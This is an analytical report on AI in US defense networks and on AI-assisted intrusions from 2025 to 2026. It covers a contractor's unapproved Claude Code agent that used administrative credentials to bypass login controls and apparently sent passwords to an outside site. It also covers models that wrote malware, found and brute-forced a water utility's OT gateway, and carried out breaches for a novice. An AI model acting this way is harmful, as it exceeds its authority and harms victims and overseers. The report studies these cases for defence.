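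OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal on August 31, 2026, ChatGPT after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Staff can use ChatGPT for planning, logistics and administration, and can build custom versions for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms. Anthropic's Claude is not on the portal because of a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over contract terms on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

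On September 22 Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used it nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official. The two figures conflict if both were current, but Mazol's was probably a few weeks old, because *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, a Foreign Policy In Focus opinion essay written soon after the August announcement, already gave 1.7 million. By either figure, more than half the department has tried the platform within ten months.

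Mazol also said the department would put the most advanced models on SIPRNet and JWICS (its top-secret network) and into its most restricted programs. OpenAI and xAI had signed agreements for classified work that spring, according to eWeek (2026).

### Advice and action in operational technology

AI in operational technology can advise staff or act on equipment. An advisory tool ranks alarms, summarizes an incident or recommends a repair, and a person then decides what to do. Other tools can change a setting or move a machine without waiting for a person to decide. If an attacker misleads an advisory tool, staff have a chance to catch the mistake before anything physical happens, but with a tool that acts, they have to notice and reverse a change that has already begun.

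Most of the public evidence concerns AI that gives advice, and much of that concerns tools for security staff rather than plant operators. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) announced a survey in which 87.7 percent of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9 percent had deployed it for more than one security function. The smaller figure is the better guide to heavy use because the larger one includes respondents who had only made plans, although the smaller one leaves out companies that rely on AI for a single function. Two of the survey's sponsors sell OT security products.

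In its *SME Questionnaire Form*, an editor's brief for an article on the same survey, the trade publication Industrial Cyber considered AI-generated alerts, risk scores and recommendations a more immediate concern than autonomous control. It worried that engineers and operators would act on them even though the AI knew little about the plant. The brief is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the survey.

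Some industrial AI does move equipment, such as the guided factory vehicles cited in Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026). Such machines generally work from cameras and sensors and do one job, so a stranger has no obvious way to reach them by email, and they are not agents in the sense used here. The training organization SANS (2026) advertised survey findings on AI systems "now connected to the control systems themselves" but gave no number. Government agencies in seven countries listed bypassed safety processes among the risks in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

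None of these sources identifies a utility where a language model can write to a controller, though such utilities may exist, since owners seldom describe their control systems in public. Lists of deployments would also miss what Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, which staff use without approval, security review or logging. For example, an engineer who describes a faulty pump to a public chatbot and follows its advice has brought AI into the plant's operation without the utility having any record of it. On the present evidence, reaching a pump through a hijacked agent is still hypothetical, whereas attackers are known to get in through exposed control panels with factory-set passwords.

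### What an agent adds to the attack surface

Connecting an agent to a network gives outsiders new ways to influence it even if no passwords change, partly because the agent reads more text from strangers. On GenAI.mil, Gemini checks its answers against Google Search. The Pentagon presented this as a way to reduce false answers, and it probably does. But anyone can publish a web page, so outsiders' text may now reach a model that military staff use for work.

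Agents also hold delegated credentials, which let a program act in a person's name. An employee logs in and passes the resulting access to the agent, and the system then treats the agent's requests as the employee's. Under least privilege, the agent should be able to do only what its task requires. If it works with the employee's full login, it can do everything the employee's account can do, and so can anyone who hijacks it. An administrator who asks an agent to tidy one folder might unintentionally give it the power to delete a server, and the log would show the administrator's name for either action.

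The system also depends on outside companies. The model may run on a vendor's computers, and the agent may use websites, add-ons and software libraries that the network's owner does not control. Thapa and colleagues point out that when many organizations depend on the same components, compromising one component can affect all of them, even if they have no other connection.

An agent is most useful when it can search records that an organization used to keep apart. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, a senior Army officer, Rey, complained that the Army's data was "siloed in all these different places" and described plans to pool it in protected storage and apply AI to it. Pooling would give commanders faster answers, but separate storage limits what a thief can learn from one stolen account. The Army would have to replace that protection with reliable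 checks on who may see which record. Even without a thief, a model that has read an informant's name might reveal it to someone in the organization who isn't cleared to know it.

### The Army's memo on its battlefield network

The Army found those checks missing in one of its own systems, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through a shared data platform. In 2025, the defense company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

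On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to Stone (2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*), Chiulli found that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job, and that the system did not log what users did. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting assessment. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain lasting access undetected.

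Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said at first that the memo had helped the Army in "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" (BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, 2025). Collins (2025) wrote on October 2 that the Army had resolved the risks. The next day, Garciga told Reuters that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, but that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities.

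These replies do not contradict the memo, since neither the companies nor Garciga denied that the prototype had lacked the controls in early September. Palantir answered a narrower point than the one Chiulli raised, because software with no coding flaws can still show every user all of its data. However, the flaw counts may overstate the risk. Automated scans flag many problems that no attacker could use, and the Army had not yet assessed most of the flaws counted.

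The Army let reporters watch the system in use the following summer. By then it combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The officials' statements answer some of Chiulli's findings better than others:

| Finding in September 2025 | Control at issue | What officials described in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
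| Any user could open all applications and data | Least privilege | "Layered" controls behind a single login, with no details |
| No log of what users did | Logging | Monitoring of applications; nothing specific about users |
| Outside applications ran without Army assessment | Software review | Code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before an application enters, then continuous scanning |

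During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. This is good evidence that the Army can now detect and stop some misbehaving software, although the officials did not say whether anyone had compromised the application. The single login was a response to soldiers typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. It seems sensible, because people find ways around a login they cannot use, but it makes the permissions behind the login more important. Nobody has published a new test of whether those permissions match each user's clearance and job.

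The Army has meanwhile moved past the prototype. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to lead the common data layer (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026). An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* said the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough".

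The faults in the memo, missing permission checks and missing logs, are ordinary failures that AI did not cause. An amateur would still have needed a valid account or a compromised application to exploit them, but with either one he might have needed hardly any skill to read what he wanted. An AI agent working for even the most junior user of the platform could have searched everything, and no log would have recorded what it did.

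### A contractor's personal agent

*A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an October 29, 2026, WIRED report by Vittoria Elliott about an agent that no one at the Pentagon had approved. WIRED's sources said that a contractor working for Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which ran on the unclassified network NIPRNet and held controlled unclassified information.

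One source said the contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. It saved code into the system for two months. The agent also needed the internet for its work, and while online it appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site but reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged it as high risk. A flaw in the site could let attackers steer a programming agent into stealing credentials.

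Accenture denied the allegations. A spokesperson said they had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not say who had investigated. The Defense Department declined to discuss the status of its networks. WIRED's sources also said Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government, although contractors must report security incidents within 72 hours. A few weeks earlier, press reports had named Accenture as the contractor in the breach of the FBI's jobs site, but no public information connects the two cases.

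The report is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed. The public evidence comes from anonymous sources who spoke to one publication, and Accenture, which has a strong interest in the outcome, contradicts them. Its statement does not make clear whether it denies that the agent was connected at all, or only that the agent sent out passwords or that anyone broke a rule. The sources' account is specific, and server logs could confirm or refute most of it, but neither Accenture nor the Pentagon has released any.

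If WIRED's account is right, the passwords were exposed, but there is no public evidence that an outsider hijacked the agent, collected the passwords or used them. The exposure would matter because a low-skill attacker could find working administrator credentials on a poorly protected website without defeating the Pentagon's defenses, though he would still need a way to use them from outside. As in the hacker's story about the Justice Department login code, an authorized person passed on access that the login system was supposed to check.

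### Whether integration lowers the skill an intruder needs

The Foreign Policy In Focus essay argues that rapid adoption gives outsiders more opportunities because it adds users, credentials, stored projects and software connections. It also argues that people grow careless with a tool that feels like conversation. These arguments are reasonable, but the essay does not measure any of these effects, and having more ways into a system does not necessarily make any of them easy for an amateur. The essay also focuses mainly on foreign intelligence services and acknowledges that the rollout has not led to a catastrophic breach.

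GenAI.mil does little to help an amateur log in to a military network, since he still needs an account. He could hijack an agent without one, but he would need a way to reach it. The case that AI makes low-skill attackers more dangerous is stronger for an intruder who already has a stolen account. The hackers who entered Rome Laboratory in 1994 had to work out which machines held what. An assistant that can search everything an account may read would spare an intruder much of that work, because he could ask in ordinary language. No public case shows an amateur doing this on a military network, but the inference is modest, since the assistant is useful to staff for the same reason.

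Defenders of GenAI.mil can reply that without it, many employees would use public chatbots or personal agents, which the Pentagon could neither monitor nor switch off. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo introducing the platform described it as a secure service that could handle controlled unclassified information, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). If WIRED's report is right, the contractor case supports the defenders' argument, because the agent ran under a personal account.

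Whether the reply succeeds depends on how many people the platform draws away from unapproved tools, compared with how many it introduces to AI. Let N be the number of people who use the platform, u the number who would use unapproved tools if it did not exist, and v the number who use them anyway. Suppose that each person using unapproved tools creates k times as much risk as a platform user. The platform then lowers the total risk if

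N + kv < ku, or k > N / (u − v).

If N is 1.7 million and the platform kept 500,000 people from using unapproved tools, it would reduce risk as long as those tools were more than 3.4 times as dangerous per person as the platform. That seems likely, because nobody reviews or logs them. If it kept only 80,000 people away, the tools would have to be more than 21 times as dangerous, which is much less certain. Nobody has published u, v or k, so these figures only show what the disagreement depends on. The calculation also treats all users alike, though one administrator with a personal agent may create more risk than thousands of people drafting memos. A fault in the central platform could also affect all its users on the same day.

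The reply is strongest for tasks that employees would use AI for anyway. An employee who is going to summarize a sensitive document with AI should do it on a platform that the department has tested. The reply is weaker as a defense of 100,000 new agents, because most of them would probably not have existed without the platform and so didn't replace anything riskier. Central control also doesn't guarantee monitoring. NGC2 was an official system with an official contract, but in September 2025 it kept no record of what its users did.

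Thapa and colleagues describe a middle course called bounded deployment. The owner limits an AI system's authority and connections, requires human approval for some actions, and keeps a way to undo them. An amateur who hijacks an agent restricted in this way gains little. The restrictions will matter for a different reason when the Pentagon extends its models to SIPRNet and JWICS, where an outsider would have great difficulty getting text to an agent. The more likely failure there is that an agent shows an authorized user records that the user is not cleared to see, which is close to what Chiulli found in NGC2.

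## Intrusions by unskilled attackers using AI, 2025 to 2026

Investigators have rarely caught an outsider hijacking someone else's AI agent, but since 2025 they have found many intruders who used AI models as assistants. Most exploited old weaknesses, such as poor passwords and logins without two-factor authentication. But the models did much of the technical work, in some cases for people who probably could not have done it themselves.

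Nearly every account of these intrusions comes from a company with a commercial interest. Security companies win customers when attacks look alarming. AI developers want to show that they catch misuse, and evidence that criminals find a model useful also advertises its capabilities. These companies' statements are therefore most credible when they play down the danger. The companies also have the best evidence, because they hold the attackers' files and conversations, and outsiders can rarely check their conclusions.

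The evidence that the attacker was unskilled is strong in some cases and missing in others:

| Attack | Dates | Attacker's skill | State involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware sold from Britain | From January 2025 | Apparently low | None known |
| Extortion of at least 17 organizations | Mid-2025 | Probably not low | None known |
| Mexican government and Monterrey water utility | December 2025 to February 2026 | Unknown, but no knowledge of OT | None known |
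| More than 600 firewalls | January to February 2026 | Low to medium | None known |
| Ukrainian soldiers and others | From August 2025 | Low to moderate | Suspected (Russia) |
| 14 companies | Reported June 2026 | Low | None known |
| More than 100 company websites | Reported October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attacks in the FBI's November warning | From August 2026 | Mixed or unknown | Suspected in the largest case (China) |
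| US aerospace sector | Reported November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

### The first company reports, 2025

By January 2025, someone in Britain was advertising ransomware on criminal forums. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and writing it used to require a good knowledge of encryption and Windows. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. The packages cost $400 to $1,200.

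Claude wrote the encryption and the parts that hid the program from security software. The seller directed the work over many rounds, packaged the result and looked for buyers. Anthropic banned the account and documented the advertisements but named no victims, so the case shows that an apparently unskilled person could make the product but doesn't show how much harm it did. It's also hard to tell from someone's requests whether they can't do a task or just find it quicker to ask, and Anthropic hedged its judgment of the seller's skill with words such as "seemingly".

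The same report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data and threaten to publish it. At least 17 organizations may have been affected in about a month, including government bodies, hospitals and emergency services. One was a defense contractor, and the stolen material included documents covered by American arms-export rules. Claude looked for exposed systems, collected passwords, chose which data to take and studied the victims' finances to work out what they could pay. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

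This criminal was probably experienced, because he gave Claude a written guide to his preferred methods and priorities, and Anthropic called the operation sophisticated. The case shows how much one such person can do with a model. Anthropic banned his accounts and started building a detector for similar activity. A ransom note in the report mentions weapons specifications, but Anthropic labeled the note a simulation, so it is not evidence of what the contractor lost.

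Anthropic also found North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies, although they apparently could not write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without it. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with already having a job. This was a state operation, and the workers didn't need to break in because employers give new programmers a login. The case is still relevant to the assumption that amateurs start without access, because North Korea used to train such workers for years, and a model may now let it place people with far less training inside a company's network. Anthropic banned these accounts too.

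### The campaign against Mexican government bodies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government bodies and copy their records. Gambit Security, a startup founded in 2024, reconstructed the campaign. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* notes that researchers learned what had happened only after recovering materials from servers the attacker controlled.

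If Gambit's count is right, the hackers stole 195 million identities and tax records, plus 15.5 million vehicle records with license plates and addresses (Live Science, *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*). Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million must include duplicates, companies or dead people. SC Media also reports the theft of civil registry files, voter lists and government employees' login details.

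Accounts differ on the number of victims and attackers. Gambit counts nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organizations and a water utility. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group.

Mexico's tax authority and its national electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Both sides have reasons to distort the facts. Government bodies seldom like to admit losing records, and Gambit had announced $61 million in funding about a week before the story broke, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. But Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved, which it probably would not have done if it had found nothing. Dragos, an industrial security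 company, also examined more than 350 of the attacker's files, though at Gambit's invitation. The intrusions therefore seem well supported, but the totals for stolen records depend much more on Gambit's own account.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude planned the intrusions and wrote and tested the software for them, while the GPT models sorted the stolen data and produced summaries in Spanish. A Gambit executive told Bloomberg that the summaries included thousands of detailed reports recommending what to attack next. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. A second program, for controlling the victims' machines remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimated that the model had cut such work from days or weeks to hours.

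The human attacker chose the victims, set the tasks and kept the operation going for about two months. The software relied on published techniques, so he did not need to invent any. This is weak evidence of low skill, because experts also use published techniques when they are enough. They may have been enough here, since Gambit counted at least 20 security flaws in the government systems. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or matched him to a known group, and he could have been a novice or a competent criminal saving time.

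### The Monterrey water utility

One victim was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area. The intruder got into its office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey the internal systems. He had not mentioned industrial equipment. Claude found a server there that passed data between the utility's office IT and its operational technology (OT), identified it as a gateway to the controls, and rated it an important target.

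The gateway had a login page protected by a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the OT. The public evidence does not show whether anyone at the utility noticed the attempts.

For OT defenders, this is the most important AI-assisted case so far, even though the attack failed. The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. Without a model, he might have copied the customer database and left, never realizing what the server was for. Dragos points out that far more criminals break into office networks than go after OT. Let I be the number of intruders who get into the office networks of utilities, a the share who recognize a route to the controls and try it, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The number of intrusions into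 OT by this route is then

I × a × s.

In Monterrey, Claude increased a, the chance of an attempt on the controls. If AI raised a from 5 to 50 percent across all utilities, ten times as many would face an attempt, and ten times as many attempts would succeed if s, the share of attempts that succeed, stayed the same. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured a with or without AI.

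Dragos found that Claude had brought no new industrial capability to the attack. It also said that it was not seeing AI independently break into and disrupt infrastructure in real attacks, and that public discussion had sometimes added to the hype. Dragos sells OT security and has little to gain from saying this, which makes the finding more credible. The finding covers the models available at the start of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

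The finding also leaves unresolved the problem described in the Maroochy and Muleshoe cases, that access to a control screen does not necessarily let an intruder produce a chosen physical effect. The platform behind the login could control equipment as well as monitor it. If the intruder had guessed the login correctly, they would still have had to learn what each command did, with or without Claude's help, before staff noticed.

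Dragos is less convincing when it warns that prevention alone is becoming insufficient and that utilities need monitoring inside their OT networks. It sells such monitoring, and at Monterrey preventive measures stopped the intruder at the last step. Its underlying argument about speed is sounder, because Claude identified the gateway within hours of the intruder entering the office network. Defenders therefore have less time than before between the first break-in and an attempt on the controls.

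### Later attacks on ministries and utilities

Unit 42 tracked a second campaign in the region from April to June 2026, against a transport organization, Mexican federal ministries, and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The second campaign's infrastructure dated to February, when the first campaign was ending, so the same people may have been involved in both, but the evidence does not establish this.

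These attackers failed several times to copy the files that hold a network's passwords, then worked through a series of numbered scripts, each correcting the one before, until they succeeded. Unit 42 took the trial and error as a sign that a language model was writing the scripts. This is weak evidence by itself, because any inexperienced programmer leaves a similar trail. The attackers' server provided stronger evidence. It ran a chat interface for language models that they had left open to the internet, so researchers could see the history of their requests.

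The humans had to spot each failure, report it to the model and run the next version. They also had to protect their own server, but did not. Unit 42 published details of the attackers' infrastructure but reported no arrests. It described a separate campaign against Brazilian banks and other financial firms as similar in its use of AI, but those attackers were probably more capable to begin with, since they had their own malicious software and tried nine versions of one program in two hours.

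### Firewalls in 55 countries

A Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. A firewall filters traffic between a network and the internet, and its settings often include passwords and a map of the network behind it. The owners of the hacked firewalls had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Amazon's security staff, who described the campaign in the AWS post *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, saw no use of flaws in the firewalls.

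Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium, and its evidence is better than most because it includes his notes. In them he recorded repeated failures, either because a system was patched or because the flaw he tried to exploit did not apply. He could run standard tools, but could not fix a failed attack or devise a new one when the usual ones did not work. He concluded that one victim's important systems were "well-protected". He usually moved on to an easier target.

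AI models from at least two companies wrote the attacker's software and his attack plans, which included time estimates and chances of success. In one case he gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further in. He had to adapt the plans himself when they did not fit what he found, and he did this poorly.

He still did serious damage. At several organizations he copied the database that held every user's password information, and he targeted backup servers, which extortionists often disable before they lock a victim's files. Amazon did not report that any ransomware followed. The number of organizations is lower than 600 because some owned several of the firewalls.

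Amazon found him because he had stored his plans, programs and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. It shared its findings with other companies and believes this made the campaign less effective, but it reported no arrest. Amazon recommends its own security products at the end of the post, but the post's main conclusion, that ordinary precautions stopped this attacker, does little to promote them and matches his own notes.

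Amazon's better argument that AI helped the attackers is that the amount and variety of custom software would normally point to a well-funded team. The large number of victims does not by itself prove what AI added, because amateurs could try common passwords on thousands of machines long before language models existed.

### Ukrainian soldiers

In May 2026 the Finnish security company WithSecure described a group it calls GREYVIBE, which had been spying on Ukrainian military, government, business and civilian targets since at least August 2025. The group sent emails that appeared to come from Ukrainian officials and ran websites for fake adult clubs. People using false female identities befriended victims on Telegram and directed them to the sites. Confirmed victims included Ukrainian combatants, many of them in Kharkiv, a city near the Russian border.

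Visitors who installed the club's phone app gave the group their contacts, photographs and last known location. A later version of the site could record audio and video of a victim during a live call. The group did not need to break into a military network, because it used personal devices that the military did not control. Crackas With Attitude had similarly exploited a personal account when it got into the CIA director's private email, but a soldier's phone can also reveal his unit's position.

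WithSecure rated the group "low-to-moderately sophisticated", citing its repeated security mistakes, such as uploading unfinished malware to a public scanning service, and its heavy reliance on language models. The mistakes are better evidence of low skill than the reliance on AI. If relying on AI counts as evidence that a group is unskilled, every group that uses AI heavily will look like an example of AI helping unskilled attackers.

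The models produced pictures for the club sites, commands to run on victims' machines, and much of the malicious software. People chose the targets and decided what to steal. The software, probably written by AI, had design flaws that exposed part of the group's own system, and WithSecure used these flaws to watch the group for an extended period. The group was still active when WithSecure published its findings.

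The Russian state may have been involved. The operators spoke Russian, worked Moscow hours and sought information useful to Russia's war. But they also had links to ordinary cybercrime, and they installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines, which is unusual for spies because it slows the machine and draws attention. WithSecure could not tell whether they worked for the state, took tasks from it or had formed a mixed team. By the test used for hacktivists, they were low-skill or a little better, since WithSecure described no tools that only a state could have supplied.

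### The novice who breached 14 companies

The best evidence of low skill comes from the working files of a man who broke into a server and ran Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex on it. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the intruder's entire working folder and gave it to the research group OALABS. The folder held records of more than 1,000 sessions, including everything he had typed.

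Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) summarizes researchers' findings about an attacker who gave AI agents vague requests. The agents worked out the details themselves. They looked for exposed services, identified weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and collected data and passwords. After each success, Claude wrote a report estimating what the stolen data might be worth. Claude blocked requests nine times and Codex once.

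The attacker was careless in ways that would be hard to fake. He asked Claude to improve his résumé, which contained his full name, education and location, and later confirmed his home internet address while checking whether someone had hacked him. The researchers believe he is a young man in Ethiopia. Kashif (2026) adds in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* that his messages were full of typing errors and that he used Claude Opus, not Anthropic's most capable models.

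The agents did nearly all the technical work of breaking in, which left the man to pick targets, keep asking the agents for help and turn stolen data into money. He seems to have failed to make money. An attempt to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency failed, and the logs contain no sign that he earned anything, though he could have sold data without telling the agents. But selling stolen data or extorting a company takes contacts, patience and some nerve, which a model doesn't provide by suggesting how to do it.

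His case also shows a limit of account bans by AI companies. He ran copies of Claude stolen from other people, at least one of them a software developer, so a ban might have cut off the victim of the theft first.

The firewall attacker, the people behind the second Latin American campaign and this novice were all discovered because they left their own material where others could get it. A careful beginner would be missing from the record. Carelessness and lack of skill probably go together, but not always, so these cases may make AI-assisted novices look clumsier than they typically are. They also make novices look more successful, because a novice whose agents never got into anything would not have had a server worth investigating.

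### The $50 website intrusions

In October 2026 a Chinese-speaking operator reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, for about $50 in model usage per attack. *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) takes its title from a remark distinguishing the case from amateur hacking. The operator's skill is unknown, and speaking Chinese is no evidence of a link to the Chinese state. The agents carried out the intrusions, but without evidence of how much the operator guided them, it is unclear whether a beginner could have done the same.

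At $50 each, a hundred attacks cost $5,000, not counting failures. RAND's lowest tier, OC1, allows up to $1,000 for an operation, which would pay for 20 such attacks. If $50 per attack is typical, cost would no longer keep many amateurs from using agents against many targets.

### The FBI warning

On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about a free program that connects a language model to a set of hacking agents. The user describes a goal, and the agents search for weaknesses, break in and copy data with little further guidance. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, had released it that summer for authorized testing and withdrew it in October after criminals began using it. Copies and a paid version remained available. The FBI wrote that the program lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once (reproduced in Hays Post, *FBI warning*,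 2026). Defense and energy were among the affected sectors.

That judgment is about what the program makes possible. It does not establish that the attackers in the FBI's examples were unskilled, and the best-documented ones may not have been. The largest attack involved ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other firms' computers. Greig (2026), a reporter for the news site The Record, wrote that Microsoft attributed it to Chinese state-backed hackers, so it belongs with state operations. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) reported that the hackers reached the cloud systems of at least 2,250 ConnectWise customers. The FBI described only "attempted sign-ins" to that many, some of which may have failed. Microsoft said some customers lost data.

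Other attackers wanted money. In South Korea, they stole personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. TechSpot blamed weak security, including missing multi-factor authentication. At the security company Barracuda, criminals found a former supplier's credential that Barracuda had never canceled. Because its logs lacked detail, Barracuda could not rule out that the intruders had reached customers' credentials, so it replaced them all. An amateur could have exploited these weaknesses by hand, though more slowly.

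Researchers also counted more than 1,600 of the program's control panels open to the internet in early November. This is a poor estimate of the number of attackers, because some owners may be legitimate testers, one attacker can run several panels, and careful users would hide theirs. The open panels do suggest that many users, like the novice, are careless.

The program's speed is a more serious problem for defenders than its methods. In some cases it gained administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. As with industrial equipment, defenders have to notice and respond before the harm is done. The program should be easier to notice because it generates so much traffic that it tends to set off alarms. But if defenders have only three hours, an alarm that goes off at 2 a.m. and isn't read until 8 a.m. comes too late for them to prevent the harm.

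The human now only had to name a target, supply a model and decide what to do with the results. Some groups had also automated getting access to a model. According to Greig, Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using the program to steal credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to find more. The FBI warned organizations and explained how to defend themselves, but copies of the program were already in circulation.

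### Google's aerospace case

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published three days after the FBI's warning, covers the misuse of Google's Gemini and other companies' AI. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) highlights the case closest to defense, in which an intruder used an AI hacking tool to break into a US aerospace network. The same findings describe Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI to analyze stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. State groups are known for these activities, but that does not establish who broke into the aerospace network. Because the intruder's skill is unknown, the case cannot count as an example of an amateur succeeding with AI.

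Google also reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, wrote that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported that both state groups and criminals were adopting systems of several cooperating agents, and that one system had turned software flaws into working attacks by itself. Google sells security services and develops one of the models involved, so it stands to benefit both from the threat and from appearing to control it.

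The Russian-speaking hackers may have been highly skilled, and somebody had to build their system, but once such a system works, the person who starts it may need very little skill. The free program described in the FBI's warning reached malicious users within two months of its release, and its developer could not take it back.

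## How much AI adds to an unskilled attacker

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. Case histories can't measure uplift, because they record only what happened with AI. This is true of the intrusions of 2025 and 2026. Without AI, the novice who breached 14 companies might have breached none of them, or three or four using free hacking tools.

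### What a proper measurement needs

An uplift study should randomly assign similar people to two groups, one with AI and one without, because people who choose to use AI may already be more motivated or skilled. The group without AI should still have internet access, since a real amateur would. If 10 percent of the group without AI break in and 25 percent of the AI group do, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5.

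The study also needs a realistic target. Unlike a practice puzzle, which has a known solution, a real network has many machines that don't bring an attacker closer to his goal. It may also have staff who notice an intruder and lock him out, so an AI agent that sets off every alarm could do well in an undefended test but badly in a real attack.

Outside cybersecurity, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that offers a good model for choosing participants. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Researchers first gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models. Without the training, a poor result might only have meant that novices didn't know how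 to use the models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what AI could add for someone who had got past those blocks.

### Trials and contests with novices

The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is a trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes how 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half were randomly assigned to use AI tools and half to work without them. The challenges covered network operations, taking over operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

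AI made no statistically significant difference. RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants generally struggled even with AI's help and almost never solved the harder challenges.

That result is weaker evidence against uplift than it seems, because a trial with about 78 people in each group can reliably detect only large effects. If 20 percent of the group without AI solved a challenge, for example, about 34 percent of the AI group would have to solve it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If AI raised the success rate by half, from 20 to 30 percent, a trial of this size would miss the effect more often than not. On the harder challenges, when nearly everyone fails with or without AI, counting solutions can't show whether AI helped people get further before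 they failed.

The trial is also out of date. Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with human performance and concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without expertise, than the language models of 2025 had. Both findings can be true, because someone using an ordinary chatbot has to understand the answer, carry it out and work out why it failed. Novices are bad at all three, and an agent does them itself. The size of the uplift from agents is still an inference, because the study compared agents with people rather than giving agents to a random half of a group of novices.

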